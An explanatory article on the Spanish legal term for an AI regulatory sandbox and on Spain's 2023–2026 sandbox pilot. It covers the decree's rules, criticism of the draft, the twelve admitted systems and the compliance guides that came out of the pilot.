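# "Espacio controlado de pruebas para la IA": the Spanish term for an AI regulatory sandbox, and Spain's pilot

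## What the phrase means, and the other Spanish names for a sandbox

"Espacio controlado de pruebas para la IA" ("controlled testing space for AI") is the official Spanish term for an AI regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop or test an AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. EU institutions, not the Spanish government, chose the phrase for the Spanish-language text of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Spain's own decree on the subject, Royal Decree 817/2023, uses "entorno controlado de pruebas" ("controlled testing environment"), and ministers, lawyers and journalists mostly say "sandbox de IA" or "sandbox".

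Spain has two schemes that go by these names, and the everyday name doesn't show that they have different legal bases and legal effects. One is a national pilot, which the government announced in 2022 and closed on 12 June 2026. The other is the sandbox that Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to have.

### Regulatory sandboxes and software sandboxes

Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces regulatory sandboxes to the United Kingdom's regulation of financial technology in 2016. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a new product under supervision, learning what the rules require while the supervisor learns what the product does. Governments have since extended the idea to energy, healthcare, transport and data protection, according to *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026).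 Marcelin cites studies in which financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment, but also a World Bank warning that paperwork and limited resources could outweigh the gains.

Programmers also use the word "sandbox", but with a different meaning. Bolivia's centre for computer incidents, CGII, describes it as an isolated, secure environment in which applications run without affecting the main system. People use one to open suspicious email attachments or study malware. The barrier is technical, and no public authority has to know about it. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the product, which may well have real users, and the code doesn't have to be isolated.

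The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is called the *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (RIA) in Spanish. Many of its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, those that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6 classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and an outside body must check before sale. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, unless it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

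### Article 3(55), clause by clause

Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms, and the sandbox is number 55. The Spanish below comes from the Official Journal of 12 July 2024 (European Union, 2024). The English is the wording Marcelin quotes.

| English | Spanish | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a controlled framework" | "un marco controlado" | A set of rules and arrangements. A building or a computer system is not required. |
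| "set up by a competent authority" | "establecido por una autoridad competente" | A company cannot create one for itself. |
| "providers or prospective providers of AI systems" | "proveedores y proveedores potenciales de sistemas de IA" | Those who develop AI systems to put on the market or into use, including newcomers with nothing on sale yet. |
| "develop, train, validate and test" | "desarrollar, entrenar, validar y probar" | The work of building the system as well as the tests at the end. |
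| "where appropriate in real-world conditions" | "en condiciones reales cuando proceda" | Trials outside a laboratory or simulation are possible but optional. |
| "an innovative AI system" | "un sistema de IA innovador" | Article 3 has no definition of "innovative". Nothing here limits the sandbox to high-risk systems. |
| "pursuant to a sandbox plan" | "con arreglo a un plan del espacio controlado de pruebas" | Provider and authority first agree a document with the aims, conditions, timetable, method and requirements. |
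| "for a limited time" | "durante un tiempo limitado" | The definition contains no number of months. |
| "under regulatory supervision" | "bajo supervisión regulatoria" | The authority oversees the work. |

The two definitions match closely. The Spanish has "and" where the English has "or" between the two types of provider, and it puts another "and" between the plan and the time limit. Neither difference changes who can take part or on what terms.

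"Espacio controlado de pruebas para la IA" literally means "controlled testing space for AI". Compared with "AI regulatory sandbox", it drops "regulatory", adds "controlled", and replaces the sandbox metaphor with a plain "testing space". "Controlled" is already in the English definition, and "regulatory" appears at the end of the Spanish one, in "supervisión regulatoria". But nearly everybody reads only the name, which could describe a company's own laboratory because it doesn't show that a public authority does the controlling. "Pruebas" also covers only the last of the four activities in the definition.

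The Act's Spanish is not uniform either. The term varies in the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 138 contains the full official phrase, but also the shorter "espacio de pruebas" for a sandbox that several countries set up together. In recital 139, the purpose of these sandboxes is to establish an "entorno de experimentación y prueba controlado", a controlled environment for experiment and testing. "Entorno", the noun in Spain's decree, therefore also occurs in the Act, and the recitals do not support the argument that "espacio" and "entorno" are separate legal categories.

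### The same name in four other languages

The European Union's French text (2024) uses "bac à sable réglementaire de l'IA", which keeps the words for both "sandbox" and "regulatory". The Italian text (European Union, 2024) has "spazio di sperimentazione normativa per l'IA", a space for regulatory experimentation, and the Portuguese text (European Union, 2024) has "ambiente de testagem da regulamentação da IA", an environment for testing the regulation of AI. *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025) gives the German name as "KI-Reallabor", roughly "AI real-world laboratory".

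Spanish and German both drop "regulatory" from the name. Of these languages, only Spanish adds "controlled" to it, although all of them use the word in the definition ("cadre contrôlé", "kontrollierten Rahmen", "quadro controllato", "modelo controlado").

The official German term lacks the adjective "regulatory", and German speakers have noticed. Hessen (2026), a report from the German state, points out that Germany already had *Reallabore* in a general sense unrelated to AI. Austria's economic chamber (WKO) restored the adjective in the title of its white paper, *Regulatorisches KI-Reallabor in Österreich*. The Italian and Portuguese names have the opposite weakness, since a newcomer could take them to mean that the rules are being tested. Participants bring an AI system to be tested, though the newcomer would be partly right, because recital 139 includes "regulatory learning" among the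 aims.

### Where the Spanish words came from

The phrase "espacio controlado de pruebas" is older than the AI Act. Spain's parliament used it in November 2020 in the law that created a sandbox for financial technology, *Ley 7/2020, de 13 de noviembre* (2020), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. The law already contains both of the nouns that now compete, *espacio* and *entorno*. Article 1 uses "entorno controlado de pruebas", while Title II, the central part of the law, regulates the "espacio controlado de pruebas", which Article 3 defines as an *entorno*. In the preamble, the legislators equated the *espacio* with what is called a "regulatory sandbox" abroad. They explained that it is "controlled" because it must be safe for the participants and for the financial system as a whole, so potential risks must be mitigated or removed.

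The gazette printed that law on 14 November. On 16 November the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, issued conclusions on regulatory sandboxes of every kind. Their Spanish title, *Conclusiones del Consejo sobre los espacios controlados de pruebas* (2020), uses the plural of the Spanish law's term. EU translators could hardly have copied the term from the gazette in two days, but drafts of either text could have influenced the other, so the dates do not settle who borrowed from whom. The Council's document is marked "OR. en", meaning that the original was in English, so "espacios controlados de pruebas" was in use as a translation of "regulatory sandboxes" well before the Commission proposed an AI law.

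The Italian and Portuguese terms had also settled by then. The Council of the EU's *Conclusioni del Consiglio sugli spazi di sperimentazione normativa* (2020) and *Conclusões do Conselho sobre ambientes de testagem da regulamentação* (2020) use the terms that later went into the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Conclusions du Conseil sur les sas réglementaires et les clauses d'expérimentation* (2020) uses "sas réglementaires" (regulatory airlocks), but the French term later changed.

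The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. De Miguel Asensio's *Propuesta de Reglamento sobre inteligencia artificial*, an early commentary, was written before there was a Spanish version to cite, so its footnote gives the English title. The Commission's Spanish summary of its plans, *Una Europa Adaptada a la Era Digital*, uses "espacios controlados de pruebas", the term the Council had used in November 2020.

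Spanish laws meanwhile continued to use different terms. A 2022 royal decree on trials in the electricity sector uses "banco de pruebas regulatorio" ("regulatory test bench"), and Law 28/2022, on start-ups, uses "entornos controlados". The government used "entorno" again for the AI pilot in November 2023. The full title of the BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) describes an "entorno controlado de pruebas" for testing compliance with the proposed EU regulation on AI. The final Act, which the EU published eight months later, uses "espacio". Spain's parliament had treated the two nouns as near-synonyms in 2020, so the government's choice of "entorno" in 2023 probably has no legal significance.

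### What people write in practice

Outside legislation, Spanish texts mostly use the English word "sandbox", often with a Spanish phrase beside it. Funcas, the research foundation of Spain's savings banks, published *Las novedades del sandbox regulatorio FinTech español* in December 2020. Its opening lines use four names for the same financial scheme: "sandbox regulatorio", "sandbox FinTech", "regulatory sandbox" and "banco de pruebas".

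Writers on AI also kept the English word. In June 2022 the trade site ESMARTCITY (2022) reported the presentation of the pilot in Brussels as the first "banco de pruebas (sandbox) regulatorio" in the EU. That September, the ministry in charge of the pilot, the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital (2022), simply wrote "sandboxes" in its Spanish summary of the draft Act. By November 2023 ESMARTCITY (2023) had adopted the decree's term but still added the English, writing "entorno controlado de pruebas o sandbox". The central bank, Banco de España (2024), likewise called the financial scheme "un sandbox o espacio controlado de pruebas". These are a few examples, not a count, but the pairing recurs so regularly that the writers evidently did not expect readers to recognise the Spanish phrase on its own.

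A literal translation of "sandbox" has had little success in Spain. WordReference's *sandbox* (2025) gives "cajón de arena" for the children's sandpit, "arenero" in Colombia and Ecuador, and "arenera" in Mexico. "Arenero" is sometimes used for regulatory schemes too. The news site ALnavío described Spain's planned financial scheme as a "sandbox o arenero".

### How each name misleads

"Sandbox" invites the software reading, but it also invites a costlier one, that the law does not apply inside. That belief has a respectable origin. Under the BOE's text of Law 7/2020, pilot projects in the financial sandbox are exempt from the specific legislation on providing financial services, and the law itself and a protocol with the supervisor govern them instead. Even there the exemption has limits, because the legislators insisted on full protection for personal data and for users of financial services,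 and on safeguards against money laundering. Someone who learned the word from finance will naturally expect an AI sandbox to switch off the AI Act. The definition in Article 3(55) contains no such exemption, and under recital 139 the sandbox exists to make sure that innovative systems *comply* with the Act and with other law. (Articles 57 to 59 do give participants certain protections, which are narrower than a holiday from the rules.)

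Lawyers call provisions that actually suspend rules "experimentation clauses". Hessen describes clauses in German law that let authorities temporarily set aside legal requirements to try out new ones. The Council listed sandboxes and experimentation clauses as two different tools in its 2020 title.

The *espacio* defined in Article 3(55) of the Act is a *marco*, or framework. Recital 138 allows it to be physical, digital or a mixture, so a company may take part without visiting a site. The word can be misread as meaning premises, especially since Article 3(44) defines an "espacio de acceso público" as a physical place that the public can enter.

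The decree's word "entorno" can be misread as a computing term, though not as a building. WordReference translates the software sense of "sandbox" as "entorno aislado" (isolated environment), and CGII uses the same two words in its definition. "Entorno controlado de pruebas" is similar enough that a software engineer who read it without context might reasonably expect a server.

None of these names distinguishes the pilot from the Article 57 sandbox, and careful writers sometimes don't either. Marcelin describes the duty of member states under the AI Act and then, citing a count that the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern made in August 2025, names Spain as the only one of the 27 with an AI regulatory sandbox "up and running". The scheme running in Spain at that date was the pilot, which is based on a decree from November 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. A reader of the briefing would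 reasonably infer instead that Spain had already done what Article 57 requires.

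## 2022 to 2023: the pilot is announced and Royal Decree 817/2023 sets its rules

The Spanish government and the European Commission presented the pilot in Brussels on 27 June 2022, fourteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, and Nadia Calviño, Spain's first vice-president, opened the event remotely, according to CEN and CENELEC (2022), two European standards bodies that sent a speaker.

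The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) describes the plan for the pilot. Spain would spend about €4.3 million from its EU recovery funds over roughly three years. Tests would begin in October 2022, and the results would come out in the second half of 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The pilot would mainly produce good-practice guidelines for companies, especially small ones, and supervision methods for the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it, and the Commission thought it might grow into a pan-European sandbox.

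Spain missed these dates. In the half-year when the results were due, the government was still deciding who could take part. It had opened pre-registration by October 2023, as esmartcity.es (2023) reported, and ministers approved the decree on 7 November. The government did not call for applicants until December 2024.

### Why test an unfinished law

Governments normally use a sandbox to learn how to change their own rules, or to relax them temporarily. Spain could do neither here, because the rules would come from the EU and apply directly. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, made this point in its opinion on the draft decree, *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023). The CNMC had already reviewed sandboxes for finance, electricity, industry, start-ups and transport, and it called this one "sui generis" because participants would volunteer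 to meet requirements that were not yet in force.

The government explains its reasons in the preamble to the decree, the BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023). It wanted companies to have guides based on actual attempts to comply when the Act arrived. The Commission could use the same material for European guidelines, and standards bodies for technical standards. Spain had also promised AI sandboxes in its recovery plan, although the CNMC noted that the plan described a different kind, with looser legal requirements for participants.

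The decree also had a political motive. In Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, two of the law firm's Madrid lawyers interpreted it as a sign that Spain wanted a leading role in AI. The Spanish government was also pressing for a deal on the AI Act before its presidency of the EU Council ended in December 2023.

The AI Act was unfinished, so the government had to choose a version to test. It chose the Council's position, in a text dated 25 November 2022 that ministers of the member states adopted that December. The Council was still negotiating with the European Parliament, which had its own amendments, and in Annex I of the decree the government undertook to update the participants' technical documents whenever the negotiations changed something relevant. The choice turned out reasonably well, because the Council text set its requirements for high-risk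 systems in Articles 9 to 15, and the final Act covers the same seven subjects under the same numbers.

### Who could apply, and with which systems

Calviño's ministry issued the decree under a provision of the 2022 start-ups law that allows controlled testing environments. Spain had a caretaker government at the time, which may handle only routine business unless it can show urgency or a general interest. The decree took effect on 10 November 2023, the day after publication. It put the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the same ministry, in charge of the pilot.

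Providers and users of AI systems could apply. Providers could be companies or public bodies. Users, meaning organisations that use a provider's system, could enter only together with that provider. Both had to be resident in Spain or have a permanent establishment there, although a foreign firm could also join a group of entities whose representative was based in Spain.

The pilot was open to high-risk systems, general-purpose systems (which perform broad functions such as translation or image recognition) and foundation models (which are trained on large amounts of unlabelled data and can be adapted to many tasks). The government included general-purpose systems because others can easily build them into high-risk ones. A provider could propose one system from each category, but SEDIA would admit only one. The system had to be ready for sale or use by the end of the pilot.

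Article 5 excluded five groups:

- systems for military, defence or national security purposes;
- systems that use subliminal techniques likely to cause harm;
- systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation in a harmful way;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places, except to look for victims or missing children, to prevent an imminent threat or terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

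Tamiz, an invented firm with fifteen employees in Zaragoza, sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and is rebuilding the ranking model. Annex II lists systems that analyse and filter job applications, so the program is high-risk, provided that the ranking really influences who gets the job and could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Tamiz qualifies as a provider. If a supermarket chain that recruits with the program wants to take part as a user, it must file its own application and name Tamiz in it.

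### From the call to the decision

SEDIA publishes a call on its website, and Tamiz has at most 20 working days to apply. Tamiz submits a signed declaration that it complies with data protection law, and a technical report that describes the program's purpose, design and stage of development and estimates how many people it will affect. If something is missing, SEDIA gives Tamiz ten days to supply it. If Tamiz doesn't, SEDIA treats the application as withdrawn.

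Officials then assess the application under Article 8. They look at:

- how innovative or technically complex the system is;
- its social, business or public-interest impact;
- how explainable and transparent the algorithm is;
- whether the firm and the system fit Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, a government statement of principles;
- the type of high risk, with the aim of a varied selection;
- for a general-purpose system, its potential to become high-risk;
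- for a foundation model, its capacity for deployment and its effect on the economy and society;
- the maturity of the system;
- the quality of the technical report;
- the size and type of provider, with credit for start-ups and small firms;
- the data protection declaration.

Tamiz's size helps its application, but its chances fall if it can't explain why its model prefers one CV to another. SEDIA wants variety, so if several recruitment tools apply, Tamiz could also lose to a weaker application from another field.

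SEDIA sends Tamiz a proposed decision, and Tamiz has ten working days to comment. SEDIA must issue its final decision within 60 working days of the call's publication, or about twelve weeks. The application period takes up the first 20 days, leaving SEDIA about 40 for everything else. If Tamiz hears nothing by the deadline, it may treat the silence as a refusal. It can appeal an express refusal to SEDIA or go straight to court.

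### What a participant had to do

Once Tamiz is admitted to the sandbox, it and SEDIA agree on an implementation plan listing the Article 11 requirements it will work on. The second column of this table gives invented examples of what each requirement might involve.

| Requirement in Article 11 | What Tamiz might do |
|---|---|
| A documented risk management system | List the ways in which the ranking could harm applicants, with a remedy for each |
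| Training, validation and test data of adequate quality | Check whether past hiring decisions in the data favour men |
| Technical documentation | Describe the model's design, data and test results, and keep the file up to date |
| Automatic logs | Record each ranking and the version of the model that produced it |
| Enough transparency for users to interpret results, without discriminatory bias | Show recruiters what moved a CV up or down |
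| Clear electronic instructions | State which jobs and languages the program suits |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter overrule the ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test whether hidden text in a CV can raise its rank |

SEDIA could provide technical guides and individual advice, and it planned monthly meetings of all participants. An unpaid group of independent experts would also help. After finishing the technical work, Tamiz must write a gender impact report on whether the requirements helped narrow the gap between women and men.

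Tamiz next carries out the self-assessment under Article 13, together with the supermarket chain if it has joined. It checks its program against the agreed plan, reviews its quality management system and confirms that its documentation is complete. SEDIA then examines the file. If SEDIA is satisfied, it invites Tamiz to present and defend its conclusions, and a successful presentation completes the stage. If SEDIA is not satisfied, Tamiz has three months to correct the failures, and SEDIA may ask for specific tests. A firm that still falls short leaves the pilot.

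SEDIA's review is therefore mainly a check of documents. Officials can demand tests but are not required to run the AI system themselves, so passing the review is weaker evidence about the system than passing an independent technical audit would be.

Tamiz must next set up post-market monitoring, which means collecting data from users and other sources to check whether the program still meets the requirements. Because the program was already on sale, Tamiz may limit this to one or a few customers. It submits a final report, and SEDIA gives it a certificate of participation and an assessment of its results.

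SEDIA could end a firm's participation early under Article 25. The grounds included a serious incident or malfunction, a risk missing from the technical report, failure to provide information and failure to commit the necessary resources. SEDIA had to hear the firm before giving a reasoned decision within 15 working days. A user had to leave if its provider did. A participant could also ask to withdraw for good reason, and the request was considered accepted if SEDIA did not respond within 15 working days.

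### What participants did not get

Participants received no payment, in money or in kind, and no compensation if SEDIA removed them. The work could be expensive for a small firm. The CNMC cited the Commission's estimate that compliance with the proposed Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, and much more in some cases.

The pilot also did not suspend any law. CVs are personal data, so Tamiz still needs a lawful basis for processing them, and it must respect intellectual property law. A firm with a new medical device would still have to pass the conformity assessment for medical devices before selling it, regardless of SEDIA's view of its self-assessment.

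Under Article 17, providers and users also remained liable for damage that the system caused in the pilot if the damage resulted from a breach of the rules or from fault, negligence or intent. If Tamiz carelessly ships a faulty update that harms a qualified applicant, the applicant can claim against Tamiz, which cannot use SEDIA's supervision as a defence.

The self-assessment has no effect outside the pilot. Article 3 allows a firm to use it as a reference for the conformity assessment under the future Act, but does not treat them as equivalent. Tamiz could reuse its documents but would still have to do the conformity assessment when the law required one.

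### What the critics of the draft obtained

The ministry put a draft out for public comment in May 2023, according to the law firm Garrigues. CECU (2023), a Spanish consumer federation, objected to the short deadline, which the ministry had justified by citing urgency almost a year after announcing the project. The CNMC gave its opinion on a later draft on 25 July. The table compares their main requests with the text in the BOE.

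| Request | Final decree |
|---|---|
| CNMC: define "foundation model" and "safety component" | Article 3 defines the first and describes the function of the second |
| CNMC: reconsider the requirement of a base in Spain | Kept |
| CNMC: reconsider the limit of one system per provider and the ban on individuals as users | Both kept |
| CNMC: reconsider the exclusion of systems made only for scientific research | Exclusion removed |
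| CNMC: make the selection criteria more precise | Still broad, but each call must state their weights |
| CNMC: give no preference to public bodies or to firms of a certain size | Preference for public bodies removed, credit for small firms kept |
| CNMC: let only public authorities write the guides | Article 18 allows third parties to prepare them |
| CNMC: keep trade secrets out of the joint meetings | General confidentiality rules, no specific limit on the meetings |
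| CECU: take account of Parliament's amendments | Council text kept, with a promise of updates |
| CECU: require a fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required |
| CECU: add insurance to the high-risk list | Life and health insurance added |
| CECU: treat every listed system as high-risk | Still only if its output matters to the decision and could create a significant risk |
| CECU: exclude police systems that predict individual offending or detect emotions | Both still eligible |
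| CECU: close the gaps in the biometric exclusion | Exceptions kept, and private uses not excluded |
| CECU: reverse the burden of proof, or make participants liable without fault | Neither |
| CECU: clarify what happens after a serious incident | SEDIA may end participation, but no express duty to switch the system off |
| CECU: give civil society a role | Experts may come from associations, with no reserved places |
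| CECU: set a reasonable deadline for publishing the guides | SEDIA chooses the date |

The government mostly accepted drafting corrections and rejected requests that would have widened access or given the public more protection. It justified requiring a base in Spain by saying that the systems might affect public order or public health. The CNMC found this justification weak because the Act would soon apply across the EU.

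CECU's most accurate warning was that Spain might allow tests of police systems that the final Act would prohibit. The Act later banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The wording of the decree's Annex II was broad enough to make such systems eligible for the pilot, though eligibility did not guarantee admission. The final Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that CECU had wanted to try out in the pilot.

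The government also obtained an opinion from the data protection agency, the AEPD. The preamble in the BOE mentions the opinion but doesn't give its content. According to the CNMC, the July draft had five annexes, none of them about data protection. The final decree has seven, and the two new ones contain the applicant's data protection declaration and a list of documents that SEDIA may demand, with a link to the AEPD's compliance checklist. The agency probably prompted these additions.

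The redrafting left at least one outdated cross-reference in the final decree. Article 21 refers readers to Article 15 for the confidentiality rules, which is where CECU found them in the May draft, but they are now in Article 18.

### When the decree expired

The decree was to last at most 36 months from 10 November 2023, or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain. SEDIA could close the pilot earlier if it considered that the pilot had served its purpose.

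The July draft would have ended the decree earlier, when the Act *entered into force*. The CNMC warned that projects could end abruptly, before participants had recovered their investment, and recommended a way to carry them over into the new legal framework. The government added no such mechanism, but it changed the expiry to the date when the Act became *applicable*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four months before the call for applicants, so under the July wording the decree would have lapsed before SEDIA had admitted anyone.

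The word "applicable" does not set a precise date either, because the Act applies in stages, the first of which began on 2 February 2025. SEDIA continued the pilot until June 2026, so it evidently did not think the first stage had ended the decree. The 36-month limit ran out on 10 November 2026, so the decree has now expired however "applicable" is interpreted.

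## December 2024 to June 2026: what the pilot did and produced

SEDIA published its call for applicants on 20 December 2024, more than 13 months after the decree. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024), which SEDIA was by then part of, did not explain the delay when it announced the call. It said only that it was keeping a promise the minister had made that October. The delay let participants work with the AI Act itself, which the EU had finished in the meantime, instead of the ministers' 2022 draft.

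SEDIA kept Royal Decree 817/2023 as the legal basis, and the government did not write a new decree for the final Act. The call's title still refers to a trustworthy-AI environment "provided for" in the 2023 decree. But SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), the slides from an information day on 9 January, takes its list of eligible uses from Annex III of the Act and adds AI in machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices. Unlike the decree, the call required every application to contain a high-risk system, so a general-purpose system or foundation model could no longer get in on that basis alone.

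SEDIA offered up to 12 places in a project of 12 to 13 months. Each application had to include between one and five small firms or start-ups, so a large company needed at least one as a partner. The original deadline was 23 January, but SEDIA's *Resolución sobre ampliación del plazo para la presentación de solicitudes* extended it after a technical fault in the ministry's online office, and applications closed on 30 January.

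SEDIA weighted the decree's selection criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Type of organisations taking part (small firms, start-ups, users, collaborators) | 25 | none |
| Innovation or technical complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
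| Fit with the Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | none |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The CNMC had objected to favouring firms by size, but SEDIA still based a quarter of the score on the type of organisation. Explainability counted for little, so Tamiz, the hypothetical CV-ranking firm, would have lost at most five points if it couldn't explain its model's outputs.

### Twelve systems from 44 applications

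SEDIA proposed its selection on 3 April 2025. Two rejected applicants objected unsuccessfully, and SEDIA's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) made the result final on 24 April. The resolution admitted 12 applications and rejected 29. The other three of the 44 were probably among those SEDIA had treated as withdrawn in an earlier, separate notice.

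The scores below come from that decision and the descriptions from the ministry's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

| Sector | Provider | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents and anomalies among vehicles and crowds at transport sites | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix Red | Protects data passing in and out of the remote management of an electricity network | 71.08 |
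| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks the age of people buying from vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on surveillance video | 72.13 |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs by how well their CVs match a vacancy | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with company projects | 53.98 |
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions | 77.00 |
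| Essential services | A Galician research foundation for information technology | Processes transcripts of calls to Galicia's 112 emergency centre | 65.45 |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Phones patients and monitors their condition through a conversational assistant | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Uses wearable sensors at home to help treat sleep problems | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates a person's risk of diabetes, obesity and other metabolic diseases | 60.45 |
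| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about an instruction document, using Google's Gemini model | 63.33 |

Neither document gives the size of each provider. In April 2025 the ministry said that up to 18 small firms and 6 start-ups would attend the first meeting, including one French entity. That total must include the providers' partners. In June 2026 the ministry gave the same figures for who submitted the 44 applications, which can't be right, since SEDIA's final decision alone lists 40 different applicants.

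SEDIA admitted the two best applications in each sector, then used the decree's variety criterion to add the best in vitro diagnostic system. The Galician health service scored 67.47 with a tool that searches medical records. It was rejected while four systems with lower scores were admitted, because medical devices had attracted 14 applications. Tinámica, the real counterpart of Tamiz, was also rejected. Its product, which selects CVs automatically, scored 50.93, about three points behind Shakers.

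Of the 29 rejected applications, eleven fell below the minimum score and eight met it but did not rank in the top two in their sector. Another, Herta's second entry, exceeded the limit of one system per provider. The remaining nine were rejected because their paperwork did not show that the system was high-risk under the decree's definition. These firms had either misjudged their own product or described it badly. Either way, this suggests that companies needed help with the most basic question in the Act, whether a system is high-risk.

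SEDIA received only five applications in education, migration and asylum, and law and justice, and rejected them all. CECU's fear that Spain would test police systems that the Act later banned therefore didn't come true. But the pilot also produced no experience with AI that marks exams, assesses asylum claims or assists judges, where a mistake can seriously harm someone who has little power to contest it.

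### Training, adaptation and simulated assessment

The pilot began in April 2025 and had three phases. For the training phase, SEDIA planned classes by the independent experts and a session on each of its draft technical guides.

In the second phase, SEDIA planned to diagnose how far each system already complied with the Act and list where it fell short. The provider and partners would then agree on an adaptation plan with a calendar, weekly targets and an estimate of the effort. They would change the system in short cycles, testing each version with users and consulting the experts when they got stuck.

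In the last phase, each provider assessed its system against every guide, declared that it complied and submitted its documents to SEDIA and AESIA, the AI supervision agency. The plan also included a simulated conformity assessment and a scheme for monitoring the system after its sale. The simulations took place, according to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), and covered robustness, demographic bias and error rates as well as documentation and human oversight. This went beyond the document check the decree required. AESIA gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the simulations were or how many systems would have passed a real assessment.

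The ministry has described this phase in two ways. In its December 2024 announcement, it promised "verification" of compliance, which would add value to a system before sale. The closing release of June 2026, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), has two versions, one using "apoyo" (support) for compliance and the other "verificación". "Support" is the safer word because "verification" might lead a customer to think the state had certified the product.

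Eleven of the twelve systems finished the pilot. Neither version of the release identifies the twelfth or explains why it did not finish. At the closing event in Madrid on 12 June 2026, María González Veracruz, the secretary of state in charge of SEDIA, gave diplomas to the providers of the eleven systems and to the experts.

### The 16 guides

The pilot's main product appeared six months before it ended. Óscar López, the minister, announced the guides on 11 December 2025 in *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* sorts them into three groups:

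- two introductions, one to the Act's scope, roles and obligations, the other to its vocabulary;
- thirteen technical guides, on conformity assessment, quality management, risk management, human oversight, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logs, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and technical documentation;
- a manual for the checklists, which comes with spreadsheets for diagnosing a system against 12 requirements.

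SEDIA trained participants with existing draft guides and revised the drafts based on their experience. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* lists checking whether the guides could be applied in practice as one of the pilot's aims. Several regulators also took part, including the data protection agency, the central bank and the aviation safety agency.

The guides are not binding, and a firm that follows one gets no legal presumption that it complies. They are meant to provide guidance until European standards bodies finish the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that will set out in detail how providers can meet the Act's requirements. AESIA promised to revise the guides once the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted it in July 2026, so the December 2025 versions describe the Act before that amendment.

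The risk management guide gives a good idea of the method. It takes a provider through the work that Article 9 of the Act requires: identify the risks of the system, analyse them, evaluate which are serious and reduce those. An accompanying spreadsheet carries out the process for several example systems. One of the examples that recur throughout the guides is a smart insulin pump, which monitors a patient's blood sugar, activity and pulse, predicts a trend and delivers the dose automatically. Its provider might identify a faulty sugar reading as a risk, work out how often it could occur and how large an overdose could follow, judge that unacceptable, and add a limit on the dose and an alarm. (These particular entries are illustrative.)

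The provider then has to record what it has done. AESIA's *Guía documentación técnica* covers what belongs in the technical file and how to keep it, and ends with a self-assessment questionnaire.

After selling the pump, the provider in AESIA's second introductory guide, *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), must collect data on how the pump behaves and what hospitals think of it, correct errors, report incidents to the authority and consider whether any change amounts to a "substantial modification". The guide illustrates that term with a program that estimates whether a complaint made at a police station is false. If the police began using it to judge whether suspects' statements are true, they would be changing its purpose, and the original assessment would no longer be enough.

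Examples like these make the law much easier to follow, but they are hypothetical and don't show how Veridas or Airbus solved an actual problem. The same guide correctly defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a system available in the EU, but then gives a doubtful explanation of it as the first time someone puts the system into service and uses it. A provider can make a system available months before anyone uses it, so a firm that relied on the explanation could get the date of its obligations wrong.

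### Weighing the results

At the closing event, González Veracruz made the government's case that regulation could make companies more competitive by creating trust. The pilot had shown "that it is possible to innovate while we regulate", according to the ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). A representative of the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, attended and praised the initiative. The ministry's August 2026 review, *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), also presents early compliance as a competitive advantage.

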